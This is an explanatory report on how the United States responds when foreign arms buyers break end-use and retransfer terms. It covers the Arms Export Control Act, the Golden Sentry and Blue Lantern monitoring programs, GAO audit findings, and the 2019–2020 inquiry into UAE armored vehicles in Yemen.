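# How the United States has responded when arms buyers broke end-use and retransfer terms

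## What arms buyers promise and what US law allows when they break the promise

Foreign governments that buy American weapons promise to use them only for certain purposes, to guard them about as well as the United States would, and not to pass them on without American consent. Promises about the purposes and conditions of use are called end-use terms. Passing a supplied item to another country, force or company is called a retransfer. Most of the law on both is in the Arms Export Control Act (AECA), which Congress passed in 1968 and gave its present name in 1976.

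If a recipient breaks its terms, the US government can go as far as ending all arms supplies to the country, but it is required to do little. Until the President or Congress formally finds that a serious violation took place, the President's one firm duty under the Act is to tell Congress that one may have occurred.

### The two kinds of sale and the promises in each

Foreign governments buy American arms by two main routes. In a government-to-government sale (officially a Foreign Military Sale), the US government procures the equipment and supplies it to the buyer. In a direct commercial sale, an American company sells directly to the buyer. The US government is not a party to that contract (Arabia, Lucas and Vassalotti, 2023, *Transfer of Defense Articles*), but the company needs an export license from the State Department.

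Commercial sales are the larger channel when measured by the value of licenses. The department licensed $226.8 billion of them in fiscal year 2025, 13% more than the year before, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Government-to-government sales came to $104.38 billion in the same year, according to Inside Government Contracts, a law firm's blog. The licensed total somewhat overstates commercial sales, because companies do not deliver everything they are licensed to sell.

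The contract in a government-to-government sale is called a letter of offer and acceptance. The Defense Security Cooperation Agency (DSCA), the Pentagon office that runs these sales, publishes the standard clauses in its *Letter of Offer and Acceptance (LOA) Standard Terms and Conditions*. The buyer agrees to use the items only for listed purposes, not to transfer them without written American consent, and to protect them to substantially the American standard. It also agrees to let American officials inspect the items, look at its inventory records and verify reports of misuse. A clause that stems from an old dispute requires every buyer, wherever it is, to agree that the arms will not go to Cyprus or help to keep the island divided.

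Commercial buyers accept comparable obligations under the State Department's arms export regulations. A company applying for a license must include the recipient's written confirmation of who will use the item and for what, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Modifying or Ending Sales of U.S.-Origin Defense Articles* (2020).

In the letter's final clause, the two governments agree to settle any disagreement by consultation and never to take it to an international tribunal or other third party. Neither government can therefore get an outside ruling on whether the buyer broke its promise or whether a suspension was unfair. American officials decide whether there was a violation, and they usually have other business with the buyer's government.

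### What the weapons may be used for

Section 4 of the AECA contains the permitted purposes. In the U.S. Code's *Purposes for which military sales or leases by the United States* are authorized, the list runs as follows:

- internal security
- legitimate self-defense
- preventing or hindering the spread of weapons of mass destruction and the means of delivering them (Congress added this one in 2002)
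- regional or collective arrangements consistent with the United Nations Charter, and collective measures that the UN requests to keep or restore peace
- public works and other development projects by the armed forces of poorer friendly countries

Almost every dispute over misuse concerns the first two items, and Congress has defined neither. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Defense Articles and Services Supplied to Foreign Recipients*, from March 2012, stresses that "internal security" and "legitimate self-defense" are not defined in the AECA, in the Foreign Assistance Act of 1961 (the companion law on military aid) or in their predecessors. The President or Congress therefore has to decide what the terms mean when a case comes up. Agreements with individual countries may not define them either. The 1952 agreement that governs Israel's use of American arms contains both phrases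 and a promise to commit no "act of aggression", but defines none of the three. A government that bombs a target across its border will nearly always call it self-defense, and no statutory definition prevents a President from agreeing.

These terms commit buyers only weakly to the laws of war. DSCA's memorandum *Revision of Section 2.2 of Letter of Offer and Acceptance Standard Terms* added a sentence to the standard letter in which the purchaser "notes its obligations" under humanitarian and human rights law, but does not promise the seller to keep them. Neither statute explicitly requires recipients to follow humanitarian law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Arms Sales and Human Rights* (2024). The Leahy laws bar American aid to military units that commit gross abuses, but the executive branch does not apply them to sales because it reads "assistance" as support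 paid for with American funds. Showing that an unlawful attack also broke the end-use terms therefore probably requires arguing that the attack fell outside the permitted purposes.

### Three kinds of violation

Section 3 of the Act, titled *Eligibility for defense services or defense articles* in the U.S. Code, covers three ways a buyer can break an agreement. A buyer commits a purpose violation by using an item for a purpose that section 4 does not allow, or that is not on the narrower list in its own agreement, if there is one. It commits a transfer violation by giving the item to an outsider, or letting an outsider use it, without the President's consent. It commits a security violation by failing to protect the item.

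The consent rule for transfers is strict on paper. The President may not approve a transfer of weapons to a country that the United States would not itself supply. For significant items, either the current owner must disable them first or the new owner must promise in writing to seek US consent before transferring them again. Large transfers also require advance certification to Congress, generally starting at $14 million for major equipment and $50 million for other items, measured at original cost. Minor American components in foreign-made weapons are exempt if the weapons go to NATO members or a few other close allies and the United States is notified within 30 days.

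Penalties under section 3 apply only to "substantial" violations. A violation can be substantial because of the quantities involved or, whatever the quantity, because of the gravity of its consequences. The Act sets no threshold in dollars, weapons or casualties, so whether a violation qualifies depends on who is judging.

The three kinds of violation also carry different consequences, and the differences are easy to miss.

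| Kind of violation | When the President must tell Congress | What a formal determination cuts off |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | When a substantial violation may have occurred | Credits and loan guarantees; also cash sales and deliveries of earlier orders |
| Transfer | On any information that an unauthorized transfer took place, however small | Credits and loan guarantees only |
| Security | When a substantial violation may have occurred | Credits and loan guarantees only |

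Section 3 therefore allows a country that pays cash to keep buying even after a formal determination that it passed American weapons to a third party. The Congressional Research Service's general summaries describe a determination as ending credits, cash sales and deliveries together, but under the statute's wording that is true only for misuse, not for the other two kinds of violation. The duty to report is stricter for unauthorized transfers than for misuse, because even the smallest transfer requires a notice and a small misuse does not.

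### Section 3, step by step

The procedure begins when the President receives information. Section 3 sets no standard of proof for that information and does not restrict its source.

Next, the President must report to Congress. Section 3(c)(2) requires the President to report "promptly" on information that a substantial violation "may have occurred", and section 3(e) requires a report "immediately" on an unauthorized transfer. The law does not set a number of days for either. As the Congressional Research Service reads the law, the report need not reach any conclusion or give more detail than it takes to show that the President has received such information. The executive branch can also avoid a section 3(c) report altogether if it judges that the suspected misuse, even if real, would not be substantial. Officials who work for the Secretary of State usually make that judgment, because the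 President has delegated much of this work to the Secretary by executive order.

The third step is optional. The President may determine that a substantial violation occurred and report it in writing, or Congress may determine it by joint resolution. Neither did so between the 1976 revision of the law and March 2012. The President can veto a joint resolution, and Congress needs a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override the veto.

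A formal determination makes the country ineligible, to the extent set out in the table. The President can then waive the ban on cash sales and deliveries by certifying to Congress that stopping them would have a "significant adverse impact" on American security. Credits and guarantees stay cut off, which matters much less to a rich country than to one that buys its arms with American money. The President cannot use the waiver if Congress adopts its own resolution against the country, whether before or after the certification.

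A country remains ineligible until the President determines that the violation has ceased and is satisfied with assurances that it will not recur. Congress can also pass a law exempting a country or imposing any penalty it chooses, subject to the President's veto.

The Congressional Research Service notes that section 614 of the Foreign Assistance Act also lets the President carry out up to $750 million of government-to-government transactions a year without regard to any provision of the AECA. The President must first find each transaction vital to national security and consult Congress. As written, this would cover sales to a country that section 3 of the AECA has made ineligible, but it does not cover commercial licenses.

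Congress added the ban on unauthorized uses, the security promise and the first penalties in 1973, and the present rules on determinations, waivers and restoration in 1976. In 1999 it required new sales agreements to reserve an American right to verify credible reports of misuse. The rules have changed little since. Counsel Stack's *Eligibility for defense services or defense articles*, a copy of section 3 from June 2026, lists no amendment after December 2014, and that amendment only added the House Foreign Affairs Committee to the recipients of certain notices. Recent efforts have focused on speeding up sales. Bills from 2025 in the Congressional Record's *Arms Export Control Act* index would ease drone sales to allies and change the dollar thresholds for notifying Congress. An executive order of February 2026, which the House Republican Policy Committee summarizes, created mechanisms to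 speed up priority cases.

### Suspension without a finding

A President can stop a shipment without using section 3. Section 2(b), as reproduced by FindLaw, has the Secretary of State decide, under the President's direction, whether a sale will happen and "whether there will be delivery or other performance" under it. Section 42(e) requires every government-to-government contract to let the United States cancel or suspend it "under unusual or compelling circumstances if the national interest so requires", according to the April 2026 copy of the section in PolicyRisk's *General provisions* (2026). The test is looser for commercial licenses, which the Secretary may revoke, suspend or amend without notice whenever that seems advisable.

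The United States can use its discretion to halt deliveries or refuse new orders without finding that the recipient did anything wrong. Doing so doesn't settle whether a substantial violation occurred, and officials can decide that later or never. According to the Congressional Research Service's 2012 account, the United States had used at least one of these options against Argentina, Israel, Indonesia and Turkey.

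A President has reasons to prefer suspending deliveries without formally determining that a violation occurred. A formal determination publicly accuses a government whose cooperation the United States presumably wants, since it armed that government. It also triggers consequences that the President did not choose and can only partly waive. A suspension can cover as little as one type of bomb or four aircraft, and the President can end it at any time without finding that the violation has stopped or getting assurances from the buyer. The President also has no earlier declaration of a violation to explain away when deliveries resume.

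When the US government cancels or suspends a sale under the standard letter, it bears its suppliers' termination costs, and Congress has authorized funds for refunds and damages in such cases. Suspension also does not remove the duty to report, so a President who holds up a shipment because of a suspected substantial violation must still notify Congress. The largest limit on cancellation and suspension is that the United States has no legal authority to compel the return of anything already delivered through either route of sale.

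### The available responses, from mildest to most severe

In the mildest response, officials receive the information and do nothing that the recipient would notice. They may still have to report to Congress, but the report need not contain a conclusion, so they may say nothing more about the matter after submitting it.

Clearance goes a little further, because officials review the incident and conclude that the recipient stayed within its terms. Section 3 has no procedure for clearing a country, but officials can do so fairly easily because the permitted purposes are undefined. A cleared government is in a stronger position than one whose case lapsed without a finding.

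In a private reprimand, American officials tell the buyer's government that it broke its terms and should stop, but weapons deliveries continue. The US government may have confirmed the violation, meaning it has judged that the buyer broke the terms, without making a formal determination that has legal effects. A warning letter causes the recipient some embarrassment, but it is not a punishment if that word means a material loss imposed because of the violation.

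The mildest material penalty is the suspension of one item under sections 2(b) and 42(e). The buyer temporarily loses a particular munition or a batch of aircraft but keeps the rest of its orders.

Excluding a country from a joint project usually hurts it more than suspending a sale, because it can lose technology and a share in future production as well as finished hardware. But a long suspension of an important aircraft could hurt more than exclusion from a minor program. The legal basis for the two measures is much the same. Under section 2(b), the Secretary of State decides whether there will be a cooperative project and what its scope will be, and contracts under such projects carry the same cancellation clause as ordinary sales.

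The most severe response is to cut off arms supplies to the country. This can happen through a formal determination under section 3, a suspension of all transfers by the executive on its own authority, or an act of Congress written for the purpose. The country still keeps the weapons it already has, so the pressure comes from withholding undelivered orders, ammunition, and the spare parts without which American aircraft eventually stop flying.

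## Finding, investigating and reporting a suspected violation

Since 1996 the AECA has required the President to run an end-use monitoring program, in which American officials check on supplied items. As far as practicable, the program must provide "reasonable assurance" that recipients keep their promises about use, transfer and security. The Pentagon monitors government-to-government sales through Golden Sentry, and the State Department monitors licensed commercial sales through Blue Lantern.

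Much of the public evidence on how well the United States finds, investigates and reports suspected violations comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. The GAO found that the Pentagon's checks mostly establish whether weapons are where they should be and seldom show how they were used. It also found that most closed cases lacked a clear recorded conclusion, and that the State Department had reported only three violations to Congress in about six years.

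### Checks on government-to-government sales

DSCA runs Golden Sentry, and the Pentagon's security cooperation offices in American embassies carry out the checks. Most equipment gets only routine monitoring, which requires each office to observe at least one American-supplied item or group of items every quarter. Staff can do this during other work.

GAO's *Northern Triangle* (2022) found that routine checks in El Salvador, Guatemala and Honduras can be very light. Officials completed one by looking at a social media post of an airplane being loaded with COVID-19 vaccines, and another by watching five helicopters fly at an Independence Day celebration. Other checks covered more equipment, including one in 2019 of ten boats, two trailers and eight vehicles.

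Sensitive items such as advanced air-to-air missiles, Harpoon anti-ship missiles and certain night vision devices get enhanced monitoring. Officials record every serial number at the outset, then repeat the count and inspect the security of the storage site each year. During one inventory, an official discovered that some night vision devices were missing, according to GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025). Another official always looked at the seals on missile containers and, if he found one broken, examined the missile for tampering.

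The embassy offices do not always do the checks. From fiscal year 2017 to 2021, the office in El Salvador met the quarterly minimum in four of the five years, and the offices in Guatemala and Honduras each met it in one. Enhanced monitoring had larger gaps. Officials in El Salvador had checked 35 of 303 sensitive items because they wrongly believed the other 268 were exempt. For Honduras, the Pentagon sent GAO a spreadsheet showing completed checks on night vision devices, then explained that its staff had not done them.

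### Checks on commercial sales

Under Blue Lantern, by contrast, State checks individual transactions that look risky. Officials may check a foreign buyer before they approve a license, after approval but before shipment, or after delivery. They want to know whether the buyer exists, whether the order is genuine and whether the goods are at the location listed on the license.

The latest figures come from State's annual report for fiscal year 2025, which the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg summarized. State began more than 390 checks in 82 countries, up from 292 in 70 countries the year before. It closed more than 350 cases and judged 27% of them unfavorable, down from more than one-third in fiscal 2024. The most common reason for an unfavorable result in 2025 was a refusal to cooperate (55 cases), followed by damaging information about a foreign party (29) and failure to confirm that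 anyone had ordered or received the goods (20).

The 27% does not measure how often buyers break their terms, because State chooses suspicious cases to check, some checks take place before anything ships, and a company can fail just by not answering questions. After a failed check, State can deny the license, remove a party from it, update its watch list of about 295,000 entities or refer the case to its compliance office. None of these steps limits what the buyer's country may purchase.

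### Why the checks rarely reveal misuse

Pentagon officials told GAO that Golden Sentry's visits verify the custody and physical security of weapons. The Pentagon did not design the visits to find out how recipients use those weapons, although the program's own guidance lists preventing misuse among its aims. In a letter replying to the 2022 report, the Pentagon said its staff are more likely to hear of misuse from a third party than to observe it, because they do not watch equipment in operation.

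The same letter defended the arrangement on the grounds that the United States also relies on buyers' assurances and on their strong interest in winning approval for future purchases. It added that concerns are rare and usually arise because a buyer honestly misunderstood when it needed American consent. That explanation is plausible for many transfers, but self-interest deters buyers only if they expect a violation to put future sales at risk.

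Relying on third parties also requires officials to follow up on their reports, and often they did not. In 2018 the *Miami Herald* reported that Honduran military police had used American-made rifles to injure and kill civilians. Neither the State Department nor the Pentagon investigated. State officials said it was unclear whether the rifles came from a commercial sale or a Pentagon program. The Pentagon had supplied M4 rifles to Honduras, but it did not answer GAO's questions about the *Herald* report. State officials also said they had not considered searching their department's human rights reports for signs of misuse. In Yemen, a much larger case, State could not show GAO that it had investigated possible misuse by Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates.

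Since 2023, the State Department has had a separate process for reports that a foreign force may have harmed civilians with American weapons. One stage includes assessing possible violations. But when GAO recommended a way to bring outsiders' allegations into the process, State replied that considering them would be impractical.

The best-documented misuse case in the 2022 report concerns Guatemala. Between 2013 and 2018, the United States gave Guatemala 220 Jeeps for task forces that fought drug trafficking near the borders. On August 31, 2018, President Jimmy Morales announced that he would not renew the mandate of a UN-backed anti-corruption commission, which was reportedly investigating his campaign finances. The same day, seven of the Jeeps, with weapons mounted, circled the US embassy and then parked in front of the commission's headquarters. American officials took this as intimidation.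 Guatemala's government replied that it had sent them to protect "different justice and security entities".

Four more allegations followed, including that a Jeep had patrolled a university whose students had protested against Morales, and that Jeeps had appeared at a 2021 protest against a mining company. The Pentagon and the State Department initially recorded only the first of the five allegations in their tracking documents.

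Neither department opened a formal investigation. The Pentagon had supplied the Jeeps under a counter-narcotics law that does not require Golden Sentry monitoring, so State concluded the case was not its responsibility. The Pentagon held that its job was only to refer cases to State. For the same reason, officials said, they did not notify Congress.

The United States still penalized Guatemala, without an investigation by State, a report to Congress or any finding under the AECA. A Pentagon policy review found repeated misuse, and in February 2019 the Pentagon stopped all further equipment and training for the task forces. It also held back 38 more Jeeps worth almost $3 million, which were still in storage in September 2022. It helped that the misuse took place outside the American embassy, where the officials concerned could see it.

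### Monitoring during a war

War makes even counts of weapons unreliable. The United States evacuated most of its officials from Ukraine in February 2022 and, after the embassy reopened that August, barred them from most areas outside Kyiv. By September 2023, it had planned to provide more than $42 billion in weapons and equipment. The Pentagon responded to the limits on access by letting Ukrainian officials report on the status of weapons that Americans could not inspect, according to GAO's *Ukraine* (2024).

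The new rules, which DSCA issued in December 2022, apply to any hostile environment. American officials no longer have to take a full serial-number inventory on delivery or repeat it every year. Trained Ukrainian officers can check items themselves and report by video call, email or text message, in some cases with barcode scanners. Routine items get even less attention. The Pentagon had delivered at least $10 billion worth of these items to Ukraine, but GAO found that it generally did not track whether they had survived.

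Self-reporting did improve the records. The Department of Defense Inspector General (2024) found that the share of sensitive items in Ukraine with overdue inventories fell from 60% in June 2023 to 12% in May 2024, and credited Ukrainian reports and better inventory procedures. Defense One (2024) reported that August that the Inspector General had found no systematic diversion of key weapons there, meaning their movement to a user or use that the supplier did not approve. Still, self-reporting works better for checking a cooperative government than one with something to hide, since a government that had secretly passed on a missile would be unlikely to report it.

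The Pentagon had records for 69% of the items under enhanced monitoring in Israel before the war in Gaza, but for only 44% in November 2024, according to an inspector general's report covered by Defense News (2025). Investigators blamed the decline on staff shortages and wartime conditions.

Poor communication between departments also makes retransfers harder to police. When other countries sent American weapons to Ukraine, Pentagon officials often did not learn that the State Department had approved the transfer until the weapons reached the border, if they learned at all. Officials cannot easily recognize an unauthorized transfer if they don't know which ones were authorized.

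### The 158 incidents on the Pentagon's list

GAO's 2025 audit gives the fullest public account of what happens once someone raises a suspicion. It covers only government-to-government transfers and incidents from January 2019 through February 2025. The auditors analyzed a list of suspected violations that DSCA keeps and shares with State, visited five countries and interviewed officials at ten diplomatic posts. They also studied 12 incidents more closely, but chose them to illustrate different types of violation and different outcomes, so the 12 are not representative of the whole list. The audit does not name the countries involved.

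In February 2025 the list held 158 incidents. State learns of most suspected violations through the embassy offices' monitoring, its officials told GAO, but the auditors also counted several other routes:

- recipients reported 15 incidents themselves, involving lost items, storage problems and modifications
- news or social media brought 12 to light, through outlets such as CNN, *The New York Times* and X
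- DSCA staff found four on visits to check compliance
- American officials learned of two through intelligence channels

Not all of the 158 incidents were serious breaches. A storage door without the specified lock breaks a security promise, but GAO's auditors noted that it probably poses less risk than a transfer to an unauthorized military unit. They did not sort the incidents by seriousness, though some entries suggested the loss of dozens of sensitive items.

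The list is also incomplete. GAO found three incidents that State had learned of by other routes but DSCA had never entered. Many more probably went unreported, because officials disagree about what to report. The Pentagon's manual requires embassy offices to report every potential violation immediately. State officials said they do not want to hear about every one, but they had issued no guidance on which ones matter. For example, one official thought a hole in a fence at a missile storage site should be reported to State, while another thought the embassy could deal with it.

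Embassy staff therefore use their own judgment. Staff in four countries told GAO they might ask the partner to fix a faulty lock before reporting it, which seems sensible. Less reassuringly, a Pentagon official said staff might not report poorly secured night vision devices for fear of disrupting relations with the host government.

Reports can also reach State late. State received reports of 17 of the incidents more than a month after DSCA did. In one case, DSCA, the regional military command and the embassy office gathered facts among themselves, and State learned of the incident more than a year after its discovery.

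### How State investigates

State's Office of Regional Security and Arms Transfers, which oversees government-to-government sales, also investigates suspected violations of their terms. It took over this task in about 2019 from an office that handles compliance in commercial trade. In July 2024, State's Foreign Affairs Manual still made the compliance office responsible for reporting violations to Congress. State then deleted that provision, and as of September 2025 the manual did not assign anyone to investigate or report violations.

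The office has no set procedure and no deadlines. Officials typically ask the embassy, State's intelligence bureau or other agencies for information and consult State's lawyers, but they design a new approach for each case. They told GAO they look into every incident but could not say how many they had reviewed. DSCA's list was the best available record, but State had left much of it blank.

| What the list contained in February 2025 | Open cases | Closed cases |
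|---|---|---|
| Some information on State's progress or findings | 20 | 62 |
| No such information | 33 | 43 |
| Total | 53 | 105 |

Of the 105 closed cases, 62 had some information, and 32 of those had a clear finding, such as whether a violation had occurred. Of the 53 open cases, 23 had reached the State Department more than three years earlier. Staff at one embassy office heard nothing back and assumed that the department had cleared their host country.

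A suspected violation may have been investigated even if paperwork is missing. In January 2023 the State Department learned that a foreign government had moved American-supplied military vehicles from one of its units to another. Officials questioned the embassy office, read the transfer agreements and consulted the lawyers. By March they had concluded that the move was not a violation but needed correcting, and in April 2025 they were still working with that government to correct it.

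In another case, DSCA reported that a country might be using an aircraft for unauthorized purposes. State decided that no violation had occurred, because the letter of offer and acceptance, which American officials had drafted, did not clearly limit how the country could use the aircraft. State then instructed the embassy to clarify the terms.

Two potentially much more serious incidents received less attention. In April 2022 State learned that an adversary had obtained American equipment, including an anti-tank missile. DSCA's list gave the missile's serial number and showed the case as closed in 2024, but the State official responsible told GAO that he had not investigated it. The other incident, from February 2020, was the alleged transfer of an American military vehicle to a terrorist organization. Five years later the case was still open and the responsible official did not remember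 it.

State confirmed some violations. One embassy reported that an unauthorized armed group was using American-supplied vehicles, which State formally recorded as a violation. State also confirmed that a country had moved fighter jets to bases that Washington had not approved, and sent it a letter. In a third case, which State classed as a transfer violation, it paused security assistance to the country and redirected millions of dollars in planned aid that it had not yet committed. This is the only incident in the audit for which GAO describes a material penalty. Because the money came from aid, the same penalty would not work on a country that pays for its own weapons.

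### New sales while cases were open

While the 12 selected incidents were under investigation, American officials approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to the 12 countries involved. State could not give GAO any documents on its findings or actions for ten of the 12 incidents.

The $46 billion shows that an open investigation did not stop new sales to these countries. That does not mean the United States rewarded serious violators. Some of the incidents may have been trivial, State judged at least one not to be a violation, and an open inquiry is a weak reason to freeze all business with an ally.

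Embassy staff must assess whether a prospective buyer will use weapons as intended and protect sensitive technology, but they may not know about earlier violations if State has not recorded or shared its findings. In one case, State had not finished investigating whether a partner had tampered with an American weapon in November 2023, and by February 2025 the government was considering supplying that partner with similar ones.

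### Why so few cases reach Congress

Section 3(c) of the AECA requires a report when a substantial violation "may have occurred", but State officials told GAO that they typically consider reporting only after confirming that a violation did occur. If they have enough evidence, they consult lawyers and write a memorandum to the Under Secretary for Arms Control and International Security. State reports the violation if the Under Secretary judges it substantial.

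State thus waits for proof of a violation, and then for a senior official's judgment, before reporting to Congress, rather than reporting when a violation may have occurred. Many investigations never reach a conclusion, so a grave allegation can remain open for years without State telling Congress about it, even though the law may have required a report at the start.

State can partly justify confirming a violation before reporting it, but not when credible information suggests a grave violation. The law does not require a report on every rumor, and officials need to know something about an incident before they can say whether it might be substantial. Confirming first is also easier to defend for small retransfers, because section 3(e) covers a transfer that "has been made", which GAO reads as requiring confirmation.

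From January 2019 through February 2025, State told Congress about three violations, and it judged none of them substantial. One was a failure to secure American-supplied items, which officials disclosed in an informal briefing. The other two were transfer violations in a single country, where a hostile armed group was operating American vehicles. State reported both in writing. The second report came 30 weeks after the determination, although section 3(e) calls for a report "immediately".

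The case in which State paused aid is probably one of these two transfer violations. State gave GAO documents on three confirmed violations, two of transfer terms and one of security terms, and it reported the same number of each to Congress. If the cases match, State paused aid over a violation that it had officially classed as not substantial.

GAO could not establish how many other incidents should have been reported to Congress. For most of them, State had no readily available evidence that it had considered whether to report them. Its officials could not confirm that they had reported five apparently unauthorized transfers on DSCA's list. They kept no official records of such decisions and searched old emails to answer the auditors' questions. A 1993 memorandum sets out a procedure for submitting cases to the Under Secretary, but the officials GAO interviewed had never heard of it.

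Officials called the test for a substantial violation subjective. They said they might consider harm to the United States, the effect on foreign relations, the protection of technology and the country's previous violations, though they had kept no consistent record of those violations. If they treat damage to relations as a reason not to report a violation, the test will favor important allies.

### What has changed since the audit

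GAO made six recommendations to State:

1. tell the Pentagon and embassies which incidents to report, and how soon
2. set required steps and deadlines for investigations
3. assign responsibility for investigations in the Foreign Affairs Manual
4. record the status and findings of each investigation
5. share them with DSCA and the embassy offices
6. write a procedure for deciding whether to report an incident to Congress, and record each decision

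State agreed to all six recommendations in writing on September 3, 2025. GAO cannot force it to carry them out, as The Intercept (2025) pointed out, and GAO's page on the audit lists all six as open. In *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), a September 1 letter to Secretary of State Marco Rubio, GAO asked for his personal attention to the fourth and sixth. State will probably carry out most of them eventually, since it had implemented 84% of the recommendations GAO made to it five years earlier.

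The Pentagon has made more progress. Under its July 2025 handbook, DSCA is to record every reported potential violation and rate its severity, according to GAO. By June 2026, the Pentagon had also made the regional commands responsible for reviewing monitoring data every quarter. For equipment outside Golden Sentry, like the Guatemalan Jeeps, the handbook now calls for the Pentagon to work with State to decide who will investigate.

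These changes should improve the records, but they will not tell officials much more about how recipients use their weapons. In 2022 GAO asked the Pentagon to evaluate whether Golden Sentry gives reasonable assurance on that point. The Pentagon agreed, but GAO reported that in December 2025 Pentagon officials were still working with State to set up the study.

The February 2026 executive order *Establishing an America First Arms Transfer Strategy* could loosen some of the rules. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to write criteria for which weapons need enhanced monitoring. It also created a group in which State, the Pentagon and the Commerce Department coordinate their checks, and directed State to plan a lighter version of the "onerous" process for approving retransfers. The Stimson Center, a think tank, concluded that these directives mostly imply less regulation. That is clearly the intention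 for retransfers, but the effect on enhanced monitoring depends on which weapons the new criteria cover.

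## Clearing the recipient after an inquiry: American weapons in Yemen

In 2015 a coalition led by Saudi Arabia, with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) as its main partner, went to war in Yemen against the Houthis, an Iran-backed movement that had seized the capital. Both countries worked with local militias and bought large amounts of American arms. GAO's *Yemen* (2022) reported at least $54.6 billion of American military support to the two countries from fiscal year 2015 through 2021, mostly equipment and services bought through government-to-government sales.

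In early 2019 journalists reported that some of this equipment had ended up with the militias. The United States held up a delivery of armored vehicles to the UAE and investigated for about a year. It then cleared the UAE and approved the sale of up to 4,569 vehicles of the same type.

### CNN's evidence

CNN first reported on February 4, 2019, that Saudi Arabia and its partners had passed American weapons to al-Qaeda-linked fighters, hardline Salafi (ultra-conservative Sunni) militias and other factions, and that some had also reached the Houthis (Elbagir, Abdelaziz and colleagues 2019, *US Arms*). According to CNN, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates used the arms as "a form of currency" to buy the loyalty of militias and tribes. One of the militias was the Abu al-Abbas Brigade, whose leader the US Treasury had listed as a terrorist in October 2017 over alleged links to al-Qaeda's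 branch in Yemen (Roque 2019, Janes).

The dispute came to center on mine-resistant, ambush-protected armored vehicles (MRAPs), which protect soldiers from roadside bombs. CNN found that the UAE had handed some of them to the Giants Brigades, a Salafi militia it supported. Defense One relayed CNN's explanation that the US military does not want its enemies to learn an MRAP's weak points, because roadside bombs caused most American troop deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq.

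The Pentagon immediately said that it had not authorized either country to retransfer any equipment to parties inside Yemen. General Joseph Votel, then head of the US command for the Middle East, said the same at a Senate hearing the day after the report. The UAE therefore could not claim American consent, and instead said that it had not violated its terms "in any manner".

In October 2019, CNN's *American weapons ended up in the wrong hands in Yemen* added evidence from the south, where UAE-backed separatists were by then fighting the government that the coalition had intervened to restore. Working with local journalists, CNN filmed mine-resistant armored vehicles (MRAPs) that militias under the separatists' Southern Transitional Council had used. One was a BAE Systems Caiman that the separatists had driven against government forces in Shabwah province that August. CNN traced it to a $2.5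 billion sale to the UAE in 2014. The serial number on its air conditioner came from a plant in Mississippi, whose owner said it had supplied the part to BAE in 2010 under an American government subcontract and did not know where the vehicle went afterwards. The serial number therefore shows only that the part was American. The link to the UAE depends on CNN's tracing and on the UAE's support for the militia using the vehicle.

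### The hold and the inquiry

After the February report, the State Department and the Pentagon opened a joint investigation under section 3 of the AECA. Congressional sources told CNN that the government had also put a hold on the latest outstanding delivery of MRAPs to the UAE (*Under shroud of secrecy US weapons arrive in Yemen despite Congressional outrage*, November 2019). A later CNN article describes the hold as covering further deliveries of American hardware, but it names only the MRAP deal, so the hold probably applied only to the MRAP delivery.

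Saudi Arabia continued to ship American vehicles to the war. On October 29, 2019, a Saudi-registered ship unloaded arms at the Yemeni port of Aden, and secretly filmed footage showed an American-made Oshkosh armored vehicle among them. This was not necessarily a violation. A State Department official said the United States did not prohibit Gulf coalition forces from using mine-resistant armored vehicles (MRAPs) in Yemen, and a buyer that takes its own vehicles to war has not transferred them to anyone.

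In a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, which CNN described in *US sends investigators to UAE and Saudi*, the State Department blamed the investigation's slow progress on "continued insufficient responses" from the Saudi and Emirati governments. American officials had visited the UAE in September, seven months after the first report, to find out what had happened to the MRAPs, and they planned to visit Saudi Arabia in November. A spokesman for the Saudi-led coalition replied that all the required information was available.

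Two American officials later told CNN that the investigation took more than a year, and one source blamed delaying tactics by the UAE. If the UAE did stall, it arguably broke its promise to let American officials verify reports of misuse, whatever it had done with the vehicles. There is no sign that the United States treated the delay as a violation.

### The clearance and the new sale

The inquiry ended in early 2020, and the US government published no findings. Most of what is known about the outcome comes from CNN's *The US cleared the way for a new arms sale*, which cites several unnamed officials. According to one source, the State Department told some congressional leaders that it was "satisfied no actual transfers were made" and had made sure that the UAE understood its agreements. With that assurance, the lawmakers agreed to a new sale.

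On May 7, 2020, the Defense Security Cooperation Agency announced that the Pentagon had approved the possible sale of up to 4,569 surplus mine-resistant ambush-protected vehicles (MRAPs) to the UAE for an estimated $556 million. CNN describes this as the next phase of the 2014 deal, which had called for about 4,500 vehicles. So the UAE got permission to proceed with the transaction the United States had put on hold.

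Some official comments are hard to reconcile with a finding that no violation had occurred. A State Department official said the UAE "now has a better understanding" of its end-use obligations, which seems an odd comment if the UAE had complied with them. A spokeswoman for Michael McCaul, the senior Republican on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called the inquiry an "investigation into the unauthorized re-transfer of MRAPs", without the word "alleged". Two years later, State officials told GAO that they had resolved the issue and considered it closed, which could mean either that the allegation was false or that the UAE had agreed to stop a violation. The outcome may have been closer to a private reprimand than the word "cleared" suggests.

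Officials also disagreed about the sale. One senior official told CNN that it served the national interest and that it "felt like a good time to push this through" while Congress was busy with the coronavirus. Another said that the Emiratis did not think they had done anything wrong, which was a bad sign for their future compliance, and that the message from the top was that President Trump wanted the sale done. These remarks are good evidence that politics affected the timing of the sale, but weaker evidence that it affected the finding, since neither official said that anyone had told the investigators what to conclude.

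Warren and Senator Chris Murphy asked the administration to publish its findings, and Murphy wanted Congress to block the sale until it did. Warren wrote that, as far as she knew, Congress had received no unclassified account of the findings. McCaul's spokeswoman said that State had repeatedly briefed the committee's staff. Section 3(e) requires a report after an unauthorized transfer, and a briefing does not meet that requirement. But if State did conclude that no such transfer took place, section 3(e) did not require a report.

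The outcome for Saudi Arabia is even less clear. Saudi officials did not answer when CNN asked whether the United States had cleared them as well. State Department officials told GAO that they had investigated every allegation of unauthorized transfers by either country in Yemen. GAO describes one Saudi case but does not give the result. It was an inquiry from 2019 through 2020 into a claim that Saudi forces had airdropped two American TOW anti-tank missiles in 2015 and lost control of them.

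### Whether the vehicles changed hands

The UAE implicitly accepted that the Giants Brigades had the MRAPs. An official told CNN that the brigades were "part of Yemeni forces" under the UAE's direct supervision, and that the vehicles therefore remained in the "collective possession" of the coalition. In October 2019 an official said that nobody had used American equipment without direct Emirati oversight, except four vehicles the enemy had captured.

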